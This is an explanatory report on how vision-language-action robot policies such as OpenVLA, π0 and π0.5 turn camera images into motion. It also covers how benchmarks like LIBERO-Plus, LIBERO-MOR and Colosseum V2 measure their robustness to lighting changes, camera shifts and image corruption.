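# Vision-language-action robot policies under visual perturbations and degraded camera input

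## From camera image to robot motion

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint readings, and outputs motion commands. In robotics, a "policy" is any rule that maps a robot's inputs to its next actions. To build a VLA policy, engineers take a vision-language model, a network already trained on internet data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots. The newsletter Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use this design.

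Most of these policies rely on cameras alone to locate objects. Outside the laboratory, the camera images rarely match the training recordings exactly. For example, someone switches off a lamp, a lens gets dirty, a bracket slips, or a wireless link drops frames. A visual perturbation is any such change in the cameras' output or the scene's appearance that leaves the task unchanged. Clean input means images captured under training conditions. A perturbation's effect on the robot depends on the loop that turns images into motion.

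### One attempt, step by step

As an example, a UR5e, an industrial robot arm with six joints, is given the instruction "put the mug on the plate". Its policy is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) give enough timings in *π0* to follow the whole attempt.

Two cameras cover the table. A third-person camera behind the arm's shoulder shows the whole workspace. A wrist camera mounted near the gripper moves with it and shows the mug in close-up only once the gripper is near it. At the start of each cycle, the policy receives one image from each camera, the instruction, and proprioception, meaning the robot's readings of its own joint angles and gripper opening (seven numbers for this arm).

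Each image first passes through the visual encoder, which divides it into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source policy of the same name that uses images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports 256 tokens per image, so each token represents a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. OpenVLA's developers also tried larger images, which tripled the training time but did not improve performance. They had to retrain the encoder on robot data to get good performance, although they note that a frozen encoder might better preserve the robust features it learned from internet-scale training. Retraining may therefore improve spatial precision but somewhat reduce tolerance of unusual images.

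The image tokens then enter the language model together with tokens for the instruction. There, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the others, which is how the model links the word "mug" to the patches that show one. Through attention, damage in one corner of an image can also affect how the model processes the rest of it.

The final part of the network, the action head, converts the result into an action chunk, a short sequence of future motion commands. In π0, a chunk holds 50 commands. The UR5e takes 20 commands a second, so a full chunk would last 2.5 seconds, but the robot executes only the first 16 commands, which takes 0.8 seconds. The system then discards the other 34 and replans, meaning it takes in new images and predicts a new chunk. Physical Intelligence's faster robots take 50 commands a second, and the system replans after 25 of them, or every half second.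 Computing a chunk takes only 73 milliseconds with three cameras on a consumer graphics card, including 14 milliseconds for the image encoders.

Between replans, the policy uses none of the frames from the cameras, which engineers call open-loop execution. A ten-second attempt therefore uses only about a dozen pairs of images. A flash of glare affects the motion only if it coincides with a replan, in which case it influences the next 0.8 seconds of movement. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect by comparing each new chunk with the unexecuted rest of the previous one, which covers the same stretch of time. The two sets of planned movements stay close while the images are clean and diverge abruptly at the first replan with a corrupted image.

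Systems differ in how much of a chunk they execute before replanning. Kim and colleagues execute every command first, so their two-armed robot runs for a full second without visual feedback. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, describe both this approach and its opposite, in which the system predicts a new chunk at every time step and blends the overlapping parts. The second approach uses every image but requires the network to run continuously. Black and colleagues tried blending for π0 and dropped it because it hurt performance.

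Ordinary motor control turns the policy's output into movement. In π0.5, the successor to π0, the network commands target positions 50 times a second, and simple controllers drive the joints towards them. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) states that the system has no additional trajectory planning or collision detection. If a bad image yields a bad chunk of actions, the motors therefore carry it out.

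### Action tokens, regression and flow matching

Action heads come in several designs, and three of them account for most of the policies in robustness studies.

OpenVLA outputs each command as seven action tokens: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Its developers divide the range of each component into 256 equal bins, leaving out the most extreme one per cent of values at either end, and give each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary. If the sideways component ran from −2 to +2 centimetres per step, a bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The network produces the seven tokens one after another, as it would produce words, which is slow. OpenVLA produces about six commands a second on a consumer graphics card and does not predict actions in chunks.

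Direct regression predicts commands as numbers instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary. Kim and colleagues did this by replacing OpenVLA's output layer with a small network, which they trained to minimise the average absolute difference between its commands and the human operator's. A single pass produces a chunk of eight commands with seven components each, or 56 numbers in all. On the same hardware, this raised the output from about 4 commands a second to about 110.

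Flow matching, the method of π0, starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a chunk. During training, the network receives a mixture of a real chunk A and random noise z, τA + (1 − τ)z, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure action). It learns to output the direction from noise to action, A − z. (The π0 and SmolVLA papers both print this difference with the opposite sign, which does not fit π0's own update rule.) In use, π0 begins with noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the predicted direction. Its advantage over regression is that different random starts can lead to different valid movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The system encodes the images once and reuses the result in all ten steps, so the refinement cannot correct a misleading image.

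### The policies in use

Six policies recur in the research on degraded camera input. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. OpenVLA-OFT is the same network, retrained by Kim and colleagues. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 to work in homes absent from its training data. The policy first writes out a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then predicts the motion for it, so it can misread the image at either stage. SmolVLA, from Hugging Face and academic partners, is a compact policy for cheap robots and consumer hardware. GR00T N1.7 is NVIDIA's general-purpose policy. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies its action head as flow matching.

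| Policy | Camera views | Proprioception | Action head | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | One third-person camera, no wrist camera | No | Action tokens | Kim and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Third-person camera; wrist camera in the fuller version | In the fuller version | Regression | Kim and colleagues |
| π0 | Two or three, typically with one wrist camera per arm | Yes | Flow matching | Black and colleagues |
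| π0.5 | Forward camera and two wrist cameras for motion; a rear camera as well for subtasks | Yes | Flow matching, after initial training on action tokens | Black and colleagues |
| SmolVLA | Top, wrist and side views in pretraining | Yes | Flow matching | Shukor and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7 | Workspace and wrist views in simulated tests | Yes | Flow matching | Lee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues |

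OpenVLA is older than the other policies and differs from them in its input as well as its action head. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), it works from a single current image with no history. If that image is degraded, the policy has no other view, earlier frame or joint reading to use instead. Results for OpenVLA therefore do not necessarily apply to policies with a wrist camera, even under the same perturbation.

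World-action models are a newer family. Developers build them by adapting a model trained on video, which already predicts how a scene will change, to output robot actions as well. The NVIDIA post *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* lists the company's own DreamZero and Cosmos Policy and Ant Group's LingBot-VA as examples. The case for them is that a vision-language model must learn how words and pixels relate to movement from scarce robot data, whereas a video model starts with some of that knowledge. The post, whose author works for a company that develops both kinds, predicts that a hybrid of the two will win.

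### Where degradation enters the loop

A perturbation may begin in the scene, such as when the sun casts a shadow across the table, someone changes the tablecloth, or a box blocks the camera's view of the mug. The image then accurately shows the changed scene. A change in the room's lighting usually affects all the cameras at once.

A viewpoint shift occurs when the camera moves relative to the robot. If someone bumps the camera stand, the picture can be as sharp and well lit as before, but a given spot in the image now corresponds to a different spot on the table. Camera extrinsics are the numbers that describe the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. Neither OpenVLA nor π0 takes them as input, so anything these policies have learned about the geometry comes from the training images.

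The sensor and lens can also degrade the image through noise in dim light, blur from movement or poor focus, or a smear on the glass, which affects only one camera. Software then compresses the image for transmission, and the network may delay or lose it. A late frame can be free of visible faults, but it shows where the gripper was moments earlier, while proprioception gives its current position. Faults from the sensor, lens and transmission are together called image corruption.

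The categories of perturbation overlap. A dark room is a change in the scene, but the camera responds with a longer exposure or stronger signal amplification, so the policy receives blur or noise as well as darkness. Benchmarks also categorize perturbations differently. Chen and colleagues sort 22 perturbations by where they intervene in the robot's loop. Ten are vision perturbations, including noise, compression, shadow, blocked views and a moved camera. These act on the image stream, while a separate "environment" group alters the simulated scene. A shadow in their test is therefore an edit to the image, whereas a real shadow falls across the objects and looks different from each camera.

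None of these faults touches proprioception, which still gives the gripper's position correctly when the images are useless. It contains nothing about the mug.

### Imitation learning and compounding error

Developers train VLA policies mostly by imitation learning. They record a human operator performing the task and adjust the network to make the operator's actions as probable as possible given the images and the instruction. In symbols, they maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recordings, where a is the recorded action chunk, o the observation (images and joint readings) and ℓ the instruction.

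The training recordings contain images captured while a skilled person controls the robot, but in use, the policy's own movements determine which images come next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the wrist camera delivers a view that few recordings contain. This makes the next prediction less reliable, so the drift can grow, a problem known as compounding error.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) calculated how much a policy's mistakes can compound. They assumed that the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε per step, measured in the situations that the expert's own behaviour produces, and that each wrong step adds a loss of at most 1. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected loss over T steps would be εT. But an early mistake can lead into situations that the expert never visited, where the measured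 ε guarantees nothing and every remaining step may go wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and affect up to T steps, so the expected extra loss can grow as εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10, compared with 0.1 without compounding. The bound is somewhat loose. If the first mistake spoils every step from then on, and mistakes are otherwise independent, the expected loss is about 5, which is still fifty times the figure without compounding.

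The formula assumes that the error rate ε comes from clean input in familiar situations, but a dirty lens takes the policy outside those conditions at the first step, before any mistake can compound. The formula also does not translate directly to action chunks. A policy that executes eight commands per chunk makes 13 predictions in 100 steps instead of one per step, though each prediction covers more motion and may be wrong more often. Kim and colleagues suggest that chunks reduce compounding error, because the gain from their faster, chunked version was largest on the longest tasks, but they did not isolate that cause.

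The worst case also leaves out recovery. A new image after each replan shows the result of the robot's own motion, and a policy that responds to it can undo a mistake. If the policy corrected every mistake after five steps, the total in the example would be about 0.5, and it would grow in proportion to T instead of T². Kim and colleagues observed both recovery and failure to recover on their two-armed robot. π0 missed a green pepper and tried the grasp again. Another policy, RDT-1B, failed to place a bowl and in some attempts still poured the ingredients where the bowl should have been. They attribute this to the policy relying too much on proprioception and too little on the images.

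A policy has to learn this kind of recovery from its training data. Black and colleagues point out in the π0 paper that polished demonstrations teach little about recovery because they contain so few mistakes. They therefore train first on a large, varied set of lower-quality demonstrations, in which operators make mistakes and correct them, and then on the polished ones.

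## How robustness to degraded images is measured

To measure robustness, researchers run a policy many times on clean input, run it again with a perturbation, and compare the success rates. A success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task within the time limit. The largest comparisons take place in simulation, where researchers can reuse the same starting position as often as they like and change one thing at a time.

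### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

Most of these comparisons start from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Robustness studies use four of its suites, with ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as on the stove or next to a cookie box. In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a different item in a basket in each task, such as butter, ketchup or orange juice. In LIBERO-Goal, the action changes, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Most LIBERO-Long tasks have two steps, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it.

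Current policies score close to the maximum on these suites. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenVLA-OFT at 97.1%, and Chen and colleagues measured 97.0% for π0.5. But the test scenes have the same rendering, lighting and camera positions as the training recordings. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* warns that a high score under those conditions may show only that the policy memorised the setup.

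Fei and colleagues found direct evidence of memorisation. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, but when they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Told to fetch the butter, for instance, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task. The policy had apparently learned which motion goes with each scene, so it can score 97% without being able to find an object in an unfamiliar image.

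### Three benchmarks with perturbed tasks

For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues varied seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and "sensor noise". The term "sensor noise" is misleading because the group consists of fog, distortion as if through textured glass, and three kinds of blur, and doesn't include the random pixel noise found in dark images.

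They generated 500 variations for each suite and factor, 14,000 in all, then removed those that all or most of their baseline policies solved. After some rebalancing, 10,030 remained. This selection makes the benchmark harder by design, but it had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, whose average over the seven factors fell from 72.9% to 71.4%.

| Policy | What distinguishes it | Clean LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus total (%) |
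|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Third-person and wrist camera | 97.1 | 69.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT with added reinforcement learning | 97.5 | 68.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | One network for all four suites | 97.6 | 67.9 |
| π0-FAST | π0 with compressed action tokens | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | No wrist camera | 95.3 | 55.8 |
| π0 | Flow matching | 94.2 | 53.6 |
| UniVLA | Plans in a learned code for actions | 95.2 | 42.9 |
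| NORA | Smaller network, 3 billion parameters | 87.9 | 39.0 |
| WorldVLA | Also learns to predict the next image | 79.1 | 25.0 |
| OpenVLA | Single third-person camera | 76.5 | 15.6 |

Scores on clean LIBERO are poor predictors of total scores on LIBERO-Plus. UniVLA beats π0-FAST by almost ten points on clean LIBERO but trails it by nearly nineteen on LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus total also reflects more than robustness to visual changes, since about 31% of the tasks change only the robot's starting pose or the instruction.

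Total scores have risen since. In a press release, ACE Robotics (2026) reported 89.0 for its own Kairos model and 85.7 for π0.5. Such scores are hard to compare without knowing each policy's training data, because training on perturbed images can raise them. Fei and colleagues also built a training set of perturbed recordings, which raised OpenVLA-OFT_m from 67.9% to 79.5%.

LIBERO-MOR uses the original 40 tasks. On each task, Chen and colleagues run 22 perturbations at three fixed severities, with five random seeds. Each policy therefore makes 13,200 perturbed attempts (22 × 3 × 40 × 5) and 200 clean ones, for a total of 93,800 attempts across seven policies. Each perturbed attempt has a clean counterpart with the same task and starting state, so different starting positions cannot explain a difference in results.

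Six of LIBERO-MOR's ten vision perturbations are filters applied to the rendered image: noise, two kinds of blur, compression, splashes and blocked areas. The other four change the simulated lights or camera before rendering. Shadows, for example, are made by dimming and re-aiming the lights.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a different simulator, ManiSkill, and has 28 tasks for one or two Franka Panda arms, ranging from lifting a cube to plugging in a charger. Of its 19 perturbations, eleven are visual: changed colours and textures, coloured light, extra objects and a moved camera. Four affect the instruction, three affect object size or position, and the last applies everything at once. None adds noise, blur or compression, so the benchmark does not test robustness to image corruption.

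Morgan and colleagues ran 200 attempts for each combination of task and perturbation. They tested π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller imitation-learning policy with no internet pretraining, after training both on 100 clean demonstrations per task. Even without perturbations, π0.5 succeeded in only 21.2% of one-arm attempts and 12.6% of two-arm attempts, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT.

The visual perturbations lowered success by an average of 7.7% and 9.9% for π0.5, against 28.6% and 29.1% for ACT. Morgan and colleagues suspect that π0.5 benefits from its pretraining and larger visual encoder. But π0.5's low success rates before perturbation make the comparison harder to interpret. Their chart of the individual perturbations shows changes in percentage points, and the success rate of a policy that seldom succeeds can fall by only a few points. The averages exclude tasks with a clean success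 rate below 10%, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Relative robustness

Relative robustness is a policy's success rate under perturbation divided by its success rate on clean input, which corrects for differences in clean performance between policies. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 succeeded in 62.68% of perturbed attempts and 97.00% of clean ones, so its relative robustness is 62.68 / 97.00 = 64.6%. Because the ratio uses overall success rates, attempts that fail on clean input but succeed under perturbation raise the score.

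| Policy | Clean (%) | Perturbed (%) | Change (points) | Relative robustness (%) | Same, vision only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00 | 62.68 | −34.32 | 64.62 | 57.97 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50 | 59.50 | −36.00 | 62.30 | 63.72 |
| CogACT | 94.00 | 58.33 | −35.67 | 62.06 | 60.98 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.00 | 57.38 | −37.62 | 60.40 | 60.05 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00 | 49.67 | −45.33 | 52.29 | 53.84 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50 | 48.64 | −43.86 | 52.58 | 51.46 |
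| UniVLA | 79.00 | 39.68 | −39.32 | 50.23 | 39.49 |

Points lost and relative robustness can rank policies differently. UniVLA lost fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT but kept a smaller share of its initial success rate, because that rate was lower.

Under perturbation, the ranking changes in the middle of the table, while π0.5 and TBD-VLA stay at the top and OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA stay at the bottom. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA tie on clean input but score 7.7 points apart under perturbation. CogACT scores one point below AVA-VLA on clean input and almost nine points above it under perturbation. One point on the clean test is only two attempts out of 200, which is too small a difference to rank these policies. The perturbed test therefore mostly separates policies that looked alike on the clean test.

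For degraded images, the last column matters more than the overall score, because the overall score gives equal weight to all 22 perturbations, including garbled instructions and delayed motor commands. On the ten vision perturbations alone, π0.5 drops from first place to fourth.

The absolute scores may be unreliable. Even at the mildest setting of every perturbation, π0.5 scores at least 21 points below its clean rate, and OpenVLA-OFT loses at least 22 points. The mildest JPEG compression, at quality 90, would be hardly noticeable to a person, yet it leaves π0.5 at 74.5%. π0.5 also scores lower with one irrelevant object added to the scene (75.5%) than with five (93.0%).

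Chen and colleagues do not explain this. Failing nearly all the LIBERO-Long tasks, which make up a quarter of the set, would lower the score by about that much, and the limit of 220 steps per attempt is tightest for long tasks. But they report that the same limit applied to the clean attempts. Until the cause is known, comparisons between perturbations in LIBERO-MOR are safer to use than the relative robustness values themselves.

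### Two perturbations at once

LIBERO-MOR applies one perturbation at a time, but a robot may face dim light and a shifted camera at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested such pairs on OpenVLA-OFT to see whether they do more damage than two independent effects would produce. They used six of their seven factors and ran 2,000 attempts for each combination.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate on clean input, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates under each perturbation alone, and s₁₁ the rate under both. Their measure is a covariance, which simplifies to

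Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

Δ is negative exactly when relative robustness to two perturbations together is lower than the product of the relative robustness to each one alone. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of attempts with a moved camera and 85.75% with a changed background. Taking 97.1% as the clean rate, its relative robustness was 59% to the first change and 88% to the second, so if the effects were independent, it would keep about 52% of its clean rate under both. It actually succeeded in 37.7% of attempts with both changes, or 39% of the clean rate.

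Fei and colleagues found that, for all 15 pairs of perturbations, the joint success rate was lower than the product of the two individual rates, which is the rate expected if the perturbations act independently. The shortfall was statistically significant (p < 0.05) for 12 pairs, and the other three all involve lighting. If some tasks are harder than others, the same tasks will tend to fail under both perturbations, which should push the joint rate above the product and makes the observed shortfall stronger evidence. Although the result covers only one policy, it suggests that scores from single perturbations are likely to overstate how well a policy copes with several at once.

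Policies also struggle with combinations in LIBERO-Gen. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* presents this benchmark, which separates tests under training conditions from tests of new combinations and new domains. The best policy, π0.5, reached 64.0% on the spatial test of new combinations and 21.2% on the task test.

### The choice of severities

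The benchmarks differ on which perturbation is worst, partly because they apply different strengths. Moving the camera is one of the two most damaging factors in LIBERO-Plus, while blocking the view does the most damage on average in LIBERO-MOR. LIBERO-Plus moves the third-person camera to as much as twice its normal distance, or swings it around the scene by 15° to 75°. LIBERO-MOR shifts it by at most 5 centimetres and 15°. LIBERO-Plus also has no blocked views.

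Even within a single benchmark, which of two perturbations does more harm can depend on their severity. At LIBERO-MOR's mildest settings, π0.5 succeeds less often with 10% of the image covered (62.0%) than with slight defocus (72.5%). At the strongest settings, it succeeds in 21.5% of attempts with 40% of the image covered and in none with heavy defocus. Covered area and blur have no common unit, so an average over three severity levels partly reflects which levels the designers chose.

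Fei and colleagues assigned LIBERO-Plus tasks to five difficulty levels by counting how many of four policies solved each one, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none). These four policies therefore fall from 100% to 0% success by definition. The levels also do not correspond to specific degrees of rotation or amounts of light.

The mix of tests also affects how models rank. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. The model struggled with precise movements but did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, and it might have lost first place if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights don't reflect any particular workplace. A site with good lighting and a poor wireless link, for example,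 would need different weights.

### Sampling error

A success rate p measured over n attempts is an estimate, with a usual 95% margin of about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 attempts and 50% success, the margin is ±7 percentage points. LIBERO-MOR tests each policy 200 times at each severity of each perturbation, so a difference of two or three points between severities could easily be due to chance.

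Real-robot tests are usually much smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports that these tests typically use at most 25 attempts per condition and almost never give confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in five of ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the formula above). For a 90% success rate, NVIDIA calculates an interval of 80.5% to 95.9% with 70 attempts and 88.0% to 91.8% with 1,030.

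Comparing two policies takes even more attempts. *How do you know if you're making progress?*, a post from Arkhangelskiy's company, Positronic Robotics, likens a gap between success rates of 47% and 53% over 20 tries to a lucky coin flip. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that gap would require roughly 1,100 attempts per policy.

Scores based on many attempts can also be less precise than the formula suggests. For LIBERO-MOR's overall scores, each based on 13,200 attempts, the formula gives a margin below one percentage point. The true margin is wider because the same 200 starting situations recur in all 66 combinations of perturbation and severity, so the attempts are not independent. Relative robustness is also affected by uncertainty in the clean success rate. For π0.5, the clean rate is based on 194 successes in 200 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from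 93.6% to 98.9%. That uncertainty alone could put its relative robustness between 63% and 67%.

### Simulation and real robots

Running more trials does not correct for differences between simulated and real image degradation. LIBERO-MOR simulates motion blur with a filter 5, 9 or 15 pixels wide, applied in a random direction whether or not anything is moving. On a real wrist camera, blur increases with the arm's speed, so images may stay sharp during a slow approach. Real faults also occur together, as in a dark room, and automatic exposure can offset part of the dimming. A simulated filter may therefore overstate or understate the effect of real degradation on a policy.

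Morgan and colleagues checked their simulation against hardware. They trained ACT on five real tasks and ran 20 attempts for each task under seven conditions. The simulated success rates accounted for about half the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). After they divided each success rate by the rate with clean images, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average. Some of that difference is sampling error, since a 50% success rate over 20 attempts has a margin of error of about ±22 points. They conclude that the simulation gives a useful estimate of relative robustness.

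That conclusion covers only a narrow range of conditions: clean input, changed colours of the object, table, background and light, a larger or smaller object, and a missing instruction. The tests did not include blurred images or moved cameras, and ACT is not a VLA policy.

PhAIL, a public leaderboard run by Positronic Robotics, tests VLA policies only on a real robot. According to *Introducing PhAIL*, a Franka FR3 arm moves items one at a time from one bin to another, and the operator does not know which of four policies is running. Each policy gets hundreds of runs. Arkhangelskiy records how long each success takes and plots the share of attempts completed over time. The plot distinguishes a slow policy from a failing one, whereas a fixed time limit counts both as failures.

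*The VLA Reality Check*, by Positronic, reports that in April 2026 the best policy reached 5% of human throughput, and the average time between human interventions was about four minutes. Throughput is not directly comparable to LIBERO's 97% success rate, since a reliable but slow robot would also score low. But a robot that needs help every few minutes is not succeeding as often as 97% suggests.

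Simulation itself may explain only part of this gap. NVIDIA designed RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, to avoid overlap between training and test scenes. The policies ranked fifth to twelfth on its leaderboard succeed in 41% to 49% of 640 attempts. The policies and tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that LIBERO scores are high partly because the test scenes are similar to the training scenes.

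Positronic also blocked the external camera. GR00T lost 22 percentage points, while OpenPI, Physical Intelligence's open-source release of its policies, lost 6. In LIBERO-MOR, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 are about equally robust to blocked views, with relative robustness of 42% and 44%. Two policies that look equally robust in simulation may therefore not be equally robust on a real robot, although the policy versions may differ between the two tests, and covering part of an image is not the same as blocking a whole camera.

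## Lighting, exposure and background textures

For a matte surface, the value a camera records in each colour channel is roughly

v = min(255, k · E · ρ), rounded to a whole number,

where E is the light falling on the surface, ρ is the share of it that the surface reflects, and k is the camera's exposure, which increases with shutter time and signal amplification. (Real cameras also apply a tone curve to these values.) Switching off a lamp changes E, and a new tablecloth changes ρ for the table. Neither moves the mug, so the correct motion stays the same.

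### Gain, colour cast, shadows and clipping

If every lamp dims by half, all pixel values fall by the same factor. A plate that was a third brighter than the table is still a third brighter, so its edge remains visible and a network could in principle ignore the change. Coloured light multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different factors. Under purely red light, a white plate and a red plate look alike, so a policy that tells objects apart by colour could confuse them.

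A shadow lowers E over only part of the table. It also adds an edge that belongs to no object and moves with the lamp, the arm or a person walking past. Shiny surfaces add highlights, which are bright spots whose position depends on both the lamp and the camera.

Clipping happens when the light exceeds the range the camera can record. Suppose a plate has a pixel value of 200 and the table has a value of 150. If the light doubles, the values should be 400 and 300, but the camera records both as 255 and the edge between them disappears. Halving the values afterwards doesn't restore the edge, because both become 127.5. Rounding can also erase the edge in dim light. At one two-hundredth of the original light, the values are 1 and 0.75, which both round to 1. Software can't recover the edge from either image. The camera has to take another image at a different exposure, or the policy has to get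 the information from another view.

Automatic exposure adjusts k to keep the average brightness of the image near a target. This cancels much of a uniform dimming, but a sunlit window in view makes the camera shorten its exposure, which leaves the table dark. A white tablecloth similarly darkens the mug, so a change of texture can also change the exposure. After someone switches on a lamp, the camera may need several frames to adjust, and a policy that replans during that time uses a badly exposed image.

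LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-MOR and Colosseum V2 all change the lights or surfaces in a simulated scene, but none lists camera exposure among its perturbations. Their results are therefore better evidence on the effects of gain, colour and shadows than on those of clipping.

### Light and background in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues vary the light's colour, its direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects and the arm cast shadows. For backgrounds, they either change the texture of the surroundings, for example from a painted wall to brick, or replace the surface of the table or floor. The success rates below are from tests they ran before filtering the tasks.

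| Policy | Clean (%) | Light (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w (no wrist camera) | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

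Under changed light, OpenVLA's relative robustness is 6%, against 88% for OpenVLA-OFT. Background changes cost OpenVLA-OFT only 4.7 points but cost WorldVLA 64.6.

Policies do not always tolerate new lighting and new textures equally well. UniVLA loses 36 points when the lighting changes and 15 when the background changes, while WorldVLA loses more from background changes than from lighting changes. This may be because WorldVLA converts each image into entries from a fixed, learned codebook, and an unfamiliar texture might produce quite different entries. Fei and colleagues did not test this guess, and OpenVLA, which has no such codebook, loses 51 points when the background changes.

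Fei and colleagues show an example in which a repositioned light casts shadows and the policy misjudges where the target object is. They also map which parts of the image OpenVLA-OFT attends to when its target is a drawer. Its attention centres on the drawer in the original scene but scatters after a background change. These examples are too few to establish how often either problem occurs.

The averages also hide large differences between task suites. The next table gives success under changed lighting in the filtered benchmark, with 274 to 297 tasks per suite.

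| Policy | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 73.7 | 93.9 | 89.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 88.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 46.0 |
| π0 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 84.2 | 74.5 |
| UniVLA | 96.6 | 25.6 | 89.6 | 65.7 |
| NORA | 66.8 | 25.3 | 60.6 | 30.3 |

When the lighting changes, UniVLA almost always succeeds at moving a bowl but fails three times out of four at putting groceries in a basket. Fei and colleagues do not explain the difference. A changed object layout produces a similar gap (69.5% success with bowls, 27.3% with groceries), so the weakness is not specific to lighting. UniVLA still succeeds in 81.5% of the grocery tasks when the background changes.

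Several light scores rose after Fei and colleagues filtered the tasks, although filtering should have made the benchmark harder. NORA's score rose from 31.0% to 45.7%, and WorldVLA's from 29.4% to 43.7%. The likely reason is that they also rebalanced the four kinds of light change. If so, some kinds lower scores much more than others, and a policy's light score depends heavily on the mix.

### Brightness and shadow in LIBERO-MOR

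Chen and colleagues test brightness by raising or lowering the intensity of the simulated lights by 0.1, 0.4 or 0.75. For shadow, they dim the lights and turn them by up to 3°, 12° or 30°. At the strongest shadow setting, the main light is at about a third of its normal intensity and the ambient light is at half.

π0.5 keeps 76.8% of its clean success rate under each perturbation. Taken at face value, a quarter of its successes depend on familiar lighting. The results by severity make that reading doubtful. As brightness changes become stronger, π0.5 succeeds in 74.0%, 75.0% and 74.5% of attempts, and as shadows become stronger, in 74.0%, 75.5% and 74.0%. If light caused the loss, a change of 0.75 should do more damage than a barely noticeable change of 0.1. The score of 74.5% also matches π0.5's result with almost invisible JPEG compression, so most of the drop probably comes from whatever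 lowers all the perturbed scores in this benchmark.

Comparing the mildest setting with the strongest avoids much of this problem. For π0.5, GR00T N1.7, OpenVLA-OFT and TBD-VLA, success rates are at most 3.5 points lower at the strongest brightness or shadow setting than at the mildest, a difference within sampling error. UniVLA is clearly more sensitive. Its success rate falls from 56.0% to 45.0% as brightness changes grow, and from 52.5% to 37.0% as shadows deepen.

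The brightness test randomly darkens or brightens the scene and pools the results. Brightening can clip pale objects, while moderate dimming mostly preserves their edges. A policy could therefore handle one change well and the other badly, and the average would not show the difference.

### Coloured light and new surfaces in Colosseum V2

Lighting was more harmful in an older benchmark, *The Colosseum* (2024), which compared four manipulation models on 20 simulated tasks under 12 kinds of change. These changes typically lowered success by 30% to 50%, and lighting was among the three most harmful, along with extra objects and a recoloured target object. The lighting test changes the colour of the lamps, according to the documentation for the benchmark's software, robot-colosseum.

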